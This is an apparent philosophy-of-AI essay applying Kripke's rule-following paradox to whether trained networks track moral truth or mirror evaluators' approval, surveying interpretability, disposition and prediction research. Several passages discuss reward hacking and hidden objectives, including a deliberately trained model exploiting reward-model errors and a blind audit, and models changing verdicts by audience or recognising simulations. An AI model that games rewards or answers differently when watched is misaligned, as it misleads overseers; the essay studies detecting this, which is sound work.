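Kripke argued that appealing to simplicity does not answer his sceptic, who claims that there is no fact about whether a person meant plus or quus. Simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses that each state a possible fact, as when a detective prefers the simplest account of a burglary, but it does not make the chosen hypothesis true. If the sceptic is right, there is no fact about which function the person meant, and the simplicity of addition cannot create one.

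In training, however, simplicity can affect which function a network learns, as well as giving an observer a reason to prefer a hypothesis. When Mingard and colleagues changed the strength of the bias towards simplicity, networks trained on the same labels learned different functions, so the bias was one of the causes of what they learned. Kripke's sceptic cannot dismiss this as the wrong kind of fact because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the sceptic allows people to cite facts of any kind.

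Suppose a developer in the changed example predicts that a network will return "not wrong" on the six disputed cases, because H is simpler and training favours simple functions. Kripke's objection does not apply to this prediction, because the trained weights already determine the six outputs, so there is a fact about whether the prediction is correct. Training's bias towards simple functions is good evidence of what those outputs are, because it helped cause them. But the weights make the prediction true, not the simplicity of H, since a network that arrived at the same weights by luck would give the same six outputs.

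The objection regains its force if someone uses simplicity to decide which outputs are errors. Suppose the network returns "wrong" on one of the six disputed cases and "not wrong" on the other five. We might say that it follows H, because the bias favoured H, and that the odd verdict is a mistake. But a departure from a tendency isn't necessarily a mistake. Water tends to run straight downhill, and it makes no error when a rock diverts it. The random starting weights and the length of training also helped cause the network's outputs, including the odd one, and the causal history doesn't show why the bias should set the standard while the other causes count as interference.

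Treating the bias as the standard of correctness would also give the wrong result when the bias leads a network to a function that is too simple. Many of the networks that Mingard and colleagues trained learned a simpler function than the one the researchers had chosen as correct. On the inputs where the two functions differ, the networks' answers were wrong, but they would count as right if the bias were the standard.

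## Internal mechanism: what the inside of a network can show

How a developer trains a network helps predict its verdicts but doesn't set the standard that makes some of them mistakes. The network's internal mechanism may set that standard. Someone who doubts that a mechanical calculator adds can take off the cover and watch a gear carry from one column to the next. One reply to Kripke's sceptic is that such a machine embodies addition, and that its construction makes it true that it computes plus and not quus.

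### Kripke's answer to the machine

Kripke answered this reply in a long footnote to his book and again in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, works from a transcript of one lecture and uses multiplication as the example. A defender of the machine can try three claims, and each meets an objection:

1. The machine multiplies because it gives the product of any two numbers. But a machine with limited storage cannot do this, since some numbers are too large for it.
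2. The machine carries out an abstract program that has no such limit. But every physical machine carries out its program imperfectly and eventually breaks down. Its outputs also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product of numbers below some enormous N and zero for the rest.
3. The machine would always give the product if it never malfunctioned. But a machine malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on which program it is supposed to run.

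Burgess regards the last objection as the crucial one. If someone specifies the program a machine runs, physics can determine whether a stuck gear is a fault. But physics doesn't determine which program the machine runs or how to read its states. A gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, and OR if high voltage stands for 0.

This hardly matters with ordinary calculators, because a designer intended them to carry out a particular algorithm. A device that fell from the sky would have no designer to consult. Burgess traces the confusion to the word "function", which can mean what a thing does or what it is for. Both natural and artificial hearts pump blood, but only an artificial heart has a maker who intended it to.

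Developers make trained networks but don't write the algorithms those networks learn. If a developer intends a network to return M, excusing harm to a stranger is a fault, but the developer can't predict from this what the network will do. Training doesn't supply a purpose either. In *Kripke contra computationalism*, Feser (2012) reports Jeff Buechner's reply to a similar proposal, that natural selection determines which program a brain runs. Buechner says that for any program selection might have favoured, some other program would have had equal survival value. Similarly, M and H score the same on the settled cases, so training on those cases selects for both equally.

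*Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the usual account of computation in physical systems, arguing that it escapes Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. The paper takes the difficulty to concern functions with infinitely many inputs, whereas a language model accepts only finitely many. But the worry about malfunction applies to finite machines too, since a gear can stick even in a machine with only four possible inputs.

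### What changes when every weight is readable

A network's weights are a file of numbers, and developers intend their computers to carry out the arithmetic that the file specifies. If a faulty memory chip changes one of the numbers, the computer has malfunctioned relative to the file. This is a good answer to Kripke's objection as it applies to hardware, but the objection still applies to the question of whether the weights themselves are a faulty version of M.

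Someone who has a network's weights can also sometimes prove a statement about every possible input, which no practical number of tests could do. Suppose a network receives familiarity as a separate input, and every weight attached to that input is zero. Then changing familiarity cannot change any verdict, and this is known without running the disputed cases.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested how well the language model GPT-6-Astra can do this kind of work on small networks. Astra could run a network at most 50 times and could not train one. In one task, it had to decide whether two networks give the same output at every point of a 16-dimensional region, and supply either a checkable proof or a point where they differ. Astra solved 83% of 1,461 problems, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined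 the answer. When the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen, such as photographs of pets, it solved 514 of 742 (69%). Its successor, Astra 6.2, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so 69% is not an upper limit.

The two kinds of problem would remain different even for a perfect solver. Whether two networks ever differ depends only on their weights, but whether they differ on photographs of pets also depends on which arrays of pixels are photographs of pets. For a language model, choosing between M and H is a problem of the second kind. To learn whether the model excuses harm to strangers, a developer has to know which texts describe harm to a stranger, and the weights alone do not identify those texts.

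### One small network and its many explanations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm that a network carries out. Their explanations have to identify both the algorithm and the parts of the network that carry out each step. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own standards pick out a single explanation. They chose networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

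Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for XOR is "A or B, but not both A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A". Both give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs, but they take different steps. When A and B are both 1, the first algorithm's intermediate condition "A or B" is true, while both of the second algorithm's intermediate conditions are false. So it seems sensible to ask which algorithm a network uses.

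The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues examined it in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they then counted the ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistently with the neurons that feed into it. Each circuit had 535.8 readings on average, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

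The other approach started from an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations could stand for each one's intermediate values. To test such a mapping, they replaced an activation with the value it takes on a different input. They then checked whether the network's output changed exactly as the algorithm's output would if its intermediate value changed in the same way. This test is demanding because it concerns causes as well as correlations, but 159 mappings passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

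When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. The researchers had expected this because they thought a network with more to do would have less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

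All these explanations agree about the outputs. XOR has four inputs, and the network's output for each was known, so the explanations disagreed only about how the network produced them. M and H, by contrast, differ in their outputs. A developer could have thousands of incompatible accounts of how a network reaches its verdicts and still know for certain that it computes H. The existence of several possible algorithms therefore doesn't imply that the function is unknown. Anyone who argues, as Arvan does, that looking inside a network cannot confirm what it has learned needs a further reason.

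A circuit can misrepresent the whole network if researchers check it on only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a network in the five-feature world computes H, and its familiarity input is 0 for familiar victims and 1 for strangers. A researcher searches for a circuit using only the 16 settled cases, where the familiarity input is always 0. Deleting that input's connections therefore changes none of the 16 verdicts. The remaining circuit passes the researcher's test perfectly, but it returns "wrong" for any harm without consent, so it computes M rather than H. A preference for sparse circuits would make this mistake more likely, since the misleading circuit has fewer connections than the accurate one.

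### Circuits in language models

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, so they use programs that search for one at a time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether different circuits for the same task do different things. In their task, a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later reads A B C again, and should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, varying how common the tokens in the sequence were.

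Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their search for the circuits a model uses to copy tokens samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which would normally suggest that the model copies them by different methods, but connections found only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the frequency ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating a search within one range also produced different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In those networks, the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections.

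This extends the work on XOR to real language models and makes non-uniqueness look fairly harmless. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes that it is harmless. Mahale studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The study varied seven choices an analyst has to make, using only options from published work. It then turned each resulting circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour arises, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. When two combinations of choices were compared, their statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common located it in the late layers.

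Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another. On individual examples, two circuits agreed barely more often than chance would predict from their accuracies (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But about a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections and were right only about half the time, so they barely count as circuits if a circuit has to reproduce the model's behaviour. The larger ones reached 95% accuracy but still tended to fail on different examples. Mahale varied the method of analysis, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied the input, so both findings could be right. Mahale's result comes from one model and one task.

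A fairly accurate circuit can still compute the wrong moral function. M and H agree on 28 of the 32 cases, so a circuit that computes M would match 87.5% of the verdicts of a network that computes H. The percentage would be higher if fewer of the test cases involved strangers. An analyst who accepts a circuit because it reproduces 95% of a model's behaviour could therefore accept one that is wrong about every case where M and H disagree.

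Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, raises a different problem, about what a group of neurons contributes. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a small language model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the 12 neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions also changed almost nothing, and those values hardly varied between questions. The preference depended partly on the neurons' signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal had anything to do with the particular city.

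Yavuz also gave three models two-step questions, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the villain, Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question whose answer was Simba usually made a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". This kind of change worked in 28 of 32 question chains. In 17 of the 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the preference alone. So a successful intervention on a group does not show that the group is the only mechanism, or that every neuron in it is necessary.

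### How networks add

Modular addition, a standard test case for this research, provides an example of two explanations that turned out to be one. Numbers wrap around as on a clock, so with 59 positions, 50 + 20 makes 11. In 2023, researchers reported that networks of different designs had learned two different algorithms, called the clock and the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined two of those trained networks. In each, a group of related neurons arranged the pairs of numbers in nearly the same flat disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise found that both kinds of network carry out one abstract algorithm, though they differ in detail. Whether two explanations conflict can therefore depend on how abstractly a researcher describes them.

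For ordinary addition, studying a model's internal mechanism has clarified something that the outputs alone left unclear. The small models that Barman and colleagues trained failed on long sums, but their scores did not show what they were computing instead. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied a more capable model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate the carry into each column before writing the columns that produce that carry.

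Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …,

where r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds column, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Adding this to 1 + 3 + 1 gives 6, the first digit of 651.

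If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, the model should make mistakes mainly when Φ is close to a whole number. In 333 + 333 + 333, Φ for the hundreds column is 0.99, so a small overestimate would produce an incorrect carry. The model's errors followed this pattern. In the best fit, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05, which implies error rates of about 42% when Φ is 0.99, about 2% when it is 0.9 and almost zero when it is 0.5.

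Two further experiments support the explanation. Wen and colleagues moved the model's internal state along the direction that separates a lower carry from a higher one, and the output digit changed. States near the boundary between the two carries had to be moved less. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict some quantity from a network's activations, to read the column total and the carry. The probe's column total and the true carry together gave the right digit 96.0% of the time, but the true column total and the probe's carry gave it 90.5% of the time, so the carry is the weaker part of the calculation. The work concentrates on the model's last layer and does not trace the whole circuit.

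Other models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that misaligned columns and borderline carries account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for separate digit positions, which fits the idea that models add column by column.

A developer who knows the mechanism can predict which untested sums such a model is likely to get wrong. The mechanism is consistent with the natural description, that the model is adding and sometimes slips. It is also consistent with the description Kripke's sceptic could give, that the model perfectly computes a function that differs from addition near whole values of Φ. The developer's prediction holds under either description. A comparable account of a model's moral verdicts could help developers identify which kinds of cases it misjudges.

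### What a mirror mechanism would look like

Wen and colleagues could usually use a single activation to predict both the correct digit and the digit the model was about to output, though these sometimes differed. A network might similarly represent both that an act harms someone without consent and that the evaluators would excuse it. Finding one of these representations would not show which of them determines the verdict.

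In a mirror mechanism, a representation of the evaluators' opinion would drive the verdict. A developer could look for one as follows:

1. Find part of the network's internal state that varies with what the evaluators would say, including in some cases where they are wrong.
2. Give it the value from a case where they would say the opposite, and leave the representations of harm and consent alone. The verdict should change.
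3. Change the representations of harm and consent, and hold the represented opinion fixed. The verdict should stay the same.

Yavuz's experiment on capitals shows why the second step replaces the value instead of setting it to zero. Deleting a signal that the network needs for every verdict could change the answer even if the signal had nothing to do with opinion.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score answers during training in place of human evaluators. They taught the model about these errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than just a list of separate habits. Four teams then investigated the model without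 knowing about this objective, and three discovered it. Their methods included examining its internal representations, as well as testing its behaviour and searching its training data.

The audit makes it plausible that investigators can sometimes detect a mirror by examining a network's internals. It does not show how often ordinary training produces one, because Marks and colleagues taught the model which errors reward models make.

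Even a clear result from the second step would leave room for doubt, because a tracker may also use human opinion as evidence. Suppose a tracker assigns a 50% probability to an act being wrong, based on a description alone, and treats the evaluators as right 90% of the time. If it represents them as condemning the act, its probability that the act was wrong rises to 90%. If a developer edits that representation so that the evaluators excuse the act, the probability falls to 10%, and the verdict changes just as it would in a mirror.

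The third step can distinguish a tracker from a mirror. Suppose the tracker receives evidence that the act harmed someone without consent, and treats this as 20 times more likely if the act was wrong than if it was not. Even with the represented opinion fixed at "not wrong", the tracker's probability that the act was wrong is now about 69%, so it returns "wrong", whereas a mirror would return "not wrong". A developer could also give the model good evidence that the evaluators are unreliable about strangers. A tracker should then give their opinion less weight, while a mirror should continue to follow it.

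A model that trusts the evaluators too much can fail this test without caring about their approval. If it believed they were right 99% of the time, the same evidence of harm would raise its probability that the act was wrong to only about 17%, and it would excuse the act. It would be reasoning as a tracker does, but if it did this in all the disputed cases, its verdicts would match H's. The mirror hypothesis would then be true of this model, because the hypothesis is about verdicts.

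The test can also miss a mirror. A network could compute H directly from harm, consent and familiarity, without representing anyone's opinion. The evaluators presumably form their own opinions this way. A developer who looked only for a representation of opinion would find nothing to edit and might wrongly conclude that the network was a tracker. To find this kind of mirror, the developer would have to look for the influence of familiarity, and a developer who shared the evaluators' blind spot would have no reason to do so.

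### Why interpretability needs behaviour

Finding a representation of the evaluators' opinion also requires telling it apart from a representation of wrongness. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the same difficulty for truth. Researchers train a probe on a model's activations for true and false sentences, and if the probe does well on new sentences, they infer that the model represents truth. But a probe for "being widely believed by experts" might do just as well, because experts believe most of the true sentences in such a dataset and few of the false ones.

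Goodman's problem arises again inside the network. A probe that detects wrongness and one that detects the evaluators' disapproval would be equally accurate on the settled cases. The choice of concepts can matter a good deal. Friedman and Duede mention a network trained on the board game Othello, for which probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers described the board in terms of black and white or whose turn it was. They also discuss an early truth probe that was trained only on affirmative sentences and failed on sentences containing a negation, so it had not detected truth in general.

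Their main argument concerns claims that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions. For belief, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers say that a representation is a belief if it is accurate, coherent with the model's other representations, present across many subjects, and used in producing outputs.
2. A state of mere acceptance can meet these conditions too. To accept something is to treat it as settled for some purpose, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence during a trial without believing in it.
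3. Belief differs from acceptance in how it varies. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is practically at stake.
4. Probing a model's activations on a fixed set of sentences does not reveal this variation.
5. Therefore, to tell belief from acceptance, researchers have to observe what the model does across a range of contexts.

They support the conclusion with an example from neuroscience. Researchers had studied the nervous systems of electric fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. They had to watch the fish hunt to learn that prey produces a much narrower signal. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

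The argument is convincing about probes, and the distinction in its third premise matters for moral verdicts. A model might accept the verdict "not wrong" to satisfy its evaluators while believing something else, and a probe trained on settled cases would not reveal this. The argument is weaker against interventions. Researchers can edit a network's internal state in many contexts, and they can sometimes prove facts about its weights without observing any behaviour.

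But even these methods depend on evidence from outside the weights. If all the weights on the familiarity input are zero, the developer can conclude that the network ignores familiarity, but only because the developer decided what that input stands for. Nobody assigns meanings to the internal states of a language model, so researchers must infer what a state represents from the texts that produce it and from its effects on the model's output.

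Friedman and Duede want researchers to combine work on mechanisms with severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Accuracy on the settled cases is not a severe test of the tracking hypothesis, since a model that computes H would pass too. Knowing the mechanism can help a developer design a better test. If the word "stranger" changes the activity of a component that makes "wrong" less likely, the developer can write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the victim is a stranger and see whether the verdicts change.

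## Counterfactual behaviour: dispositions and untested cases

Testing a model on a pair of cases shows what it does with those two, but developers also want to know what it would do with cases they have not tested. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Philosophers call such a property a disposition. According to dispositionalism, following a rule consists in being disposed to answer as the rule requires. On this view, someone who had never added 68 and 57 would still have meant plus and not quus, because they would have answered 125 if anyone had asked.

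According to dispositionalism, a model follows M if it would return M's verdict on every case, including cases nobody tests. Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite, include dispositions to make mistakes, and concern what a person would answer rather than what the person should answer.

### Numbers too large to add

People's dispositions to answer sums fit addition, but they also fit a function that returns 5 when the numbers are too long to read out in a lifetime.

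According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that could never occur. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, a person might have an extended disposition to add enormous numbers by repeating steps they already perform. Boghossian answered that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its physical nature, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. They would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't give them the potential to be world champion.

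Jared Warren's reply, as Guardo (2021) explains it in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, is that a person has a composite disposition to give a sum if they are disposed to carry out each step separately, even if they would die before finishing. This reply does not require a larger brain. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, points to other relevant dispositions. A person told that two vast numbers sum to 5 would reject the answer without calculating. If asked to add 1 to a vast number ending in 7, they would change the 7 to an 8 and ignore the other digits. These dispositions rule out some rivals to addition, but Jackman grants that a rival whose answers are wrong by a single digit is harder to exclude.

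The objection matters less for a network, because a developer can run the network on any input it accepts without having to imagine it with extra capacity. Composite dispositions would also be a poor guide to a network's behaviour. The small models that failed on long sums may have been able to add each column separately. If so, they had a composite disposition to give the correct answers, even though they did not give them.

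### Mistakes and normal conditions

The objection from error is harder to answer. A simple dispositionalist has to say that someone who always forgets to carry means some function other than addition by "plus" and applies it perfectly.

Warren therefore counts only dispositions to give an answer in the overwhelming majority of situations where nothing interferes with the person's thinking, and to give it again on rechecking. This excludes answers people give when drunk or exhausted, and slips they would correct.

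A developer could apply a similar standard to a model by counting only verdicts that stay the same across rewording and repeated sampling, with the computer working properly and nobody trying to trick the model. If the model returned "wrong" in 97 of 100 such trials, the other three verdicts would be errors. This is a sensible way to separate a tendency from noise, but a model that computes H may return "not wrong" about strangers in all 100 trials. Warren's account would then imply that the model follows H without error, and would rule out that it follows M but misjudges strangers.

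The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a circularity objection to Warren's account. Someone who means addition will answer 125 in normal conditions, but so will someone who means a quus-like function and reliably misapplies it. Warren has to rule out the second possibility, and it is unclear how he could do so without requiring, as part of "normal conditions", that the person means addition. A developer would face the same problem with the verdicts on strangers. The developer might count conditions as normal only if no irrelevant feature influences the model, but calling familiarity irrelevant assumes that M is the standard.

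Guardo adds an objection that would apply even if Warren's restrictions always picked out addition. People have dispositions to answer when drunk as well as when sober, and Guardo asks why only the sober ones should determine which answers are correct. Sobriety at least seems a natural choice for people, but it is less clear what a language model's normal state would be. For example, a model might condemn harm to a stranger when asked about it directly, but excuse the same harm when it comes up in the middle of a long task.

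Jackman proposes that all of a person's dispositions contribute to what they mean. A use of a word is a mistake if it conflicts with other, more entrenched dispositions. Someone who calls a distant raccoon a "cat" in poor light is mistaken because they would call it a raccoon up close and don't believe that cats turn into raccoons when people approach.

On Jackman's account, a model whose verdicts match H can still be following M. Suppose a language model excuses harm to a stranger, but also affirms that strangers matter as much as friends, and withdraws its verdict when it compares the two cases side by side. If those responses are more entrenched than the verdict, the verdict is a mistake by the model's own standard. But the account needs a wide range of behaviour. A network that only labels the 32 cases has no other responses that could conflict with its verdicts. A consistent mirror would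 also affirm that strangers matter less, so its verdicts would not be mistakes. Even if the verdict is a mistake, a developer should expect the model to repeat it in similar conditions.

Kripke's remaining objection is that someone who means addition *should* answer 125, while a disposition only implies that they would. Jackman replies that an answer is justified if it fits with the rest of a person's use of the word. The objection's force also depends on the kind of "should" involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he meant only a hypothetical "should", such as what a speaker should say if they want to use a word correctly. In this sense, a developer who wants a tracker can say that the model should return "wrong" for harm to strangers. But this "should" depends on the developer's aim,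 so it doesn't show that the model itself follows M.

### Four ways to ask what a model would say

When people ask what a model would say if things were different, they may have any of four changes in mind:

| What is different | How a developer could find out | A model that computes M | A model that computes H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | run the model on the new case | changes its verdict when M does | changes its verdict when H does |
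| The stated audience | run the same case with a different reader named | same verdict | same verdict |
| The training labels | train another model | verdicts usually change | verdicts usually change |
| The moral truth | no known way | no information | no information |

Changing the case is the most direct test, as when a tester replaces a familiar victim with a stranger.

Changing the stated audience tests whether a model adapts its answers to whoever will judge them. *The Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (2025), a blog post, describes a man, Johnson, who forgets to carry unless an instructor is there to correct him. If his dispositions settled what he meant, he would mean "maddition", which gives the sum when an instructor is present and the sum without carrying when nobody is. A model might similarly condemn harm to strangers when told that strangers will read its answer, and excuse it when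 told that the evaluators will.

M and H do not depend on who reads the answer, so a model whose verdict changed with the reader would compute a third function, which matches H when the evaluators are the audience. Some evaluation simulators might work this way, if they have learned to identify the evaluator from the prompt. A change of verdict is evidence against tracking, because the reader's identity has no bearing on whether the act was wrong. An unchanged verdict is weaker evidence for tracking, because a model that has learned H as a fixed function would also give the same verdict to every audience, and a model might not treat the prompt's description of its readers as true.

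The third change is to the training labels. Trackers depend on their evidence, so a model that would have given different verdicts after different training isn't necessarily a mirror. An astronomer who receives forged photographs, for example, may draw false conclusions by good methods. Suppose the evaluators had labelled all 16 familiar cases "not wrong". A tracker that ignores familiarity, and so computed M from the original labels, would now return "not wrong" everywhere, which changes 8 of its 32 verdicts. A mirror that computed H would change only 4, because it already excused harm to strangers.

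Retraining also produces a different network, so it is better evidence about the training process than about the original model. It can still help show where verdicts come from. If a pretrained language model still condemned harm after training on many labels that excused it, its verdicts would have to depend partly on something other than those labels, such as its earlier training on human writing.

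### If the moral truth were different

The fourth change looks like the best test of all. If harming people without their consent were not wrong, surely a tracker would stop condemning it, while a mirror would continue to copy the evaluators. This is a familiar way to test a belief. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, define two properties that philosophers use for this purpose:

- A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, using the same method.
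- A belief is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on that question, or on a similar enough one, using the same method.

Basic moral truths pose a problem for the sensitivity test. They state that anything with certain non-moral features has a certain moral property. Philosophers widely hold that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. If so, basic moral truths are necessary, meaning they hold in every possible situation. In the five-feature world, "harm without consent is wrong" is one of them.

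On the standard account, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the possible situations closest to ours in which P is true. If P is impossible, there are no such situations, and every statement beginning "if P were true" counts as true. So if harm without consent could not fail to be wrong, it is true of every model that it would return "not wrong" if such harm were not wrong, and also true that it would still return "wrong". We therefore can't learn anything about a model from either statement.

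The test still doesn't separate the tracker from the mirror if we reject the standard account and accept, as some philosophers do, that counterfactuals about impossible situations can be false. Changing only the basic moral truths would leave the acts, the evaluators, the labels and the weights the same, so the tracker would give the same verdicts as before and fail the test along with the mirror. Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that people's beliefs about how conscious experience depends on the brain seem to fail in the same way, so failing cannot be a special defect of moral beliefs.

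Mathematics provides another parallel. Clarke-Doane argues in *Debunking Arguments* that if arguments about the origins of our moral beliefs undermine those beliefs, similar arguments undermine our mathematical beliefs. People test a calculator by trying it on other sums, not by asking what it would display if 68 + 57 were not 125.

The question does make sense for a particular act. If the act had not been wrong, it would have been different in some non-moral way. In the five-feature world, either nobody would have been harmed or the victim would have consented. A developer can make that change and run the model again, but this changes the case and keeps the moral standard fixed. Nobody can vary the moral truth on its own, so a usable test has to vary either the non-moral facts or something about the evaluators, such as who they are or what they think.

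Even this version of the sensitivity test can miss a blind spot. Suppose a model that computes H returns "wrong" about harm to a familiar victim. If the victim had consented, the act would not have been wrong and the model would have returned "not wrong", so its verdict is sensitive. But the verdict isn't safe if the victim could easily have been a stranger, because the model would then have returned a false verdict.

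Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a similar failure involving a computer that identifies prime numbers. Jan, who relies on it, learns that it has been stuck on the answer "prime" for the last ten numbers, which all happened to be prime. Those ten numbers could not have been composite, and the computer could not easily have given different answers for them. Jan's beliefs are still unsafe, because Jan could easily have entered a composite number, which the computer would have called prime.

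Applying safety to H requires judging which cases are similar. Clarke-Doane and Baras offer no general account of what makes one question similar enough to another. The evaluators might say that harm to a stranger is too different from harm to a friend to count as a similar case, and they would then consider the model's verdict about the friend safe.

Philosophers also disagree about how much sensitivity and safety matter. Clarke-Doane and Baras defend the principle that if evidence undermines a belief without being evidence that it is false, it must do so by giving a reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, reply that some versions of the principle conflict with clear cases of undermining, and that others are too weak to protect moral beliefs from arguments about their evolutionary origin. Bogardus and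 Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, reject both sensitivity and safety as accounts of knowledge and argue instead that knowing something requires believing it because it is true.

By that standard, a network that arrived at M by luck might know nothing about morality. It would still be a tracker, because the tracking hypothesis concerns only its verdicts. To find out why a model condemns an act, researchers must still vary the act or people's opinion of it, either in the prompt or by editing the model's internal representations.

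### Cases that nobody can run

Developers cannot always change the case and run the model again, since some situations are too dangerous to stage and a model may recognise a simulation. When they can't, they have to predict its behaviour from what they have observed elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much an observer can infer under favourable assumptions. It assumes that the agent always chooses the best decision according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the agent. The observer sees the agent's circumstances, decisions and results, but not its internal model.

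Bellot and colleagues' main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, two of which naturally have blood pressure at a certain level. An observer wants to predict which treatment the system would choose if a second drug brought every patient's blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the observations. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of patients taking the second drug and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. The models differ only on the three types of patient that the observer never saw at that blood pressure, and this difference reverses the system's choice.

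The observations do limit what the system could believe. Let Δ be its estimate of how much more often treatment 1 would succeed than treatment 0 if every patient took the second drug. The lowest value that fits the observations is

Δ_min = P₁(level, success) + P₀(level, failure) − 1,

where P₁(level, success) is the proportion of all patients who naturally have that blood pressure and do well on treatment 1, and P₀(level, failure) is the proportion who have it and do badly on treatment 0. In the example, this gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The highest possible value is 0.8. The range includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. If the two proportions had been 0.8 and 0.7, Δ would have been at least 0.5, and the observer would have known that the system would not choose treatment 0.

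The rarer the relevant blood pressure is in the observations, the closer the lower limit on Δ gets to −1, the lowest value possible before any observations. The evaluators' training cases contain no strangers, so the model's behaviour in training would put almost no constraint on predictions about a world where every victim is a stranger.

The results so far assume that the observer knows the system's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned a different goal, which only correlates with the results the observer measures. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can't infer anything about the system's choices in new environments. If at least 90% of the patients who do well by the observer's measure also do well by the system's, the lower limit in the example is −0.64, compared with −0.4 when the goals are the same.

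Whether a model aims at correct verdicts or approved ones depends on a hidden goal of this kind. For the calculation, the observer needs to know only how the two goals are related in training, where correct and approved verdicts coincide on every settled case. But this agreement does not help with strangers, because the training cases include none.

Another result is that observing the agent's decisions can never show that it regards group membership as unimportant. Suppose that, in the observed environment, a decision produces an average outcome of 0.7 for people in one group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent might believe that the same people would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 had they belonged to the other group, since every value in that range fits the observations.

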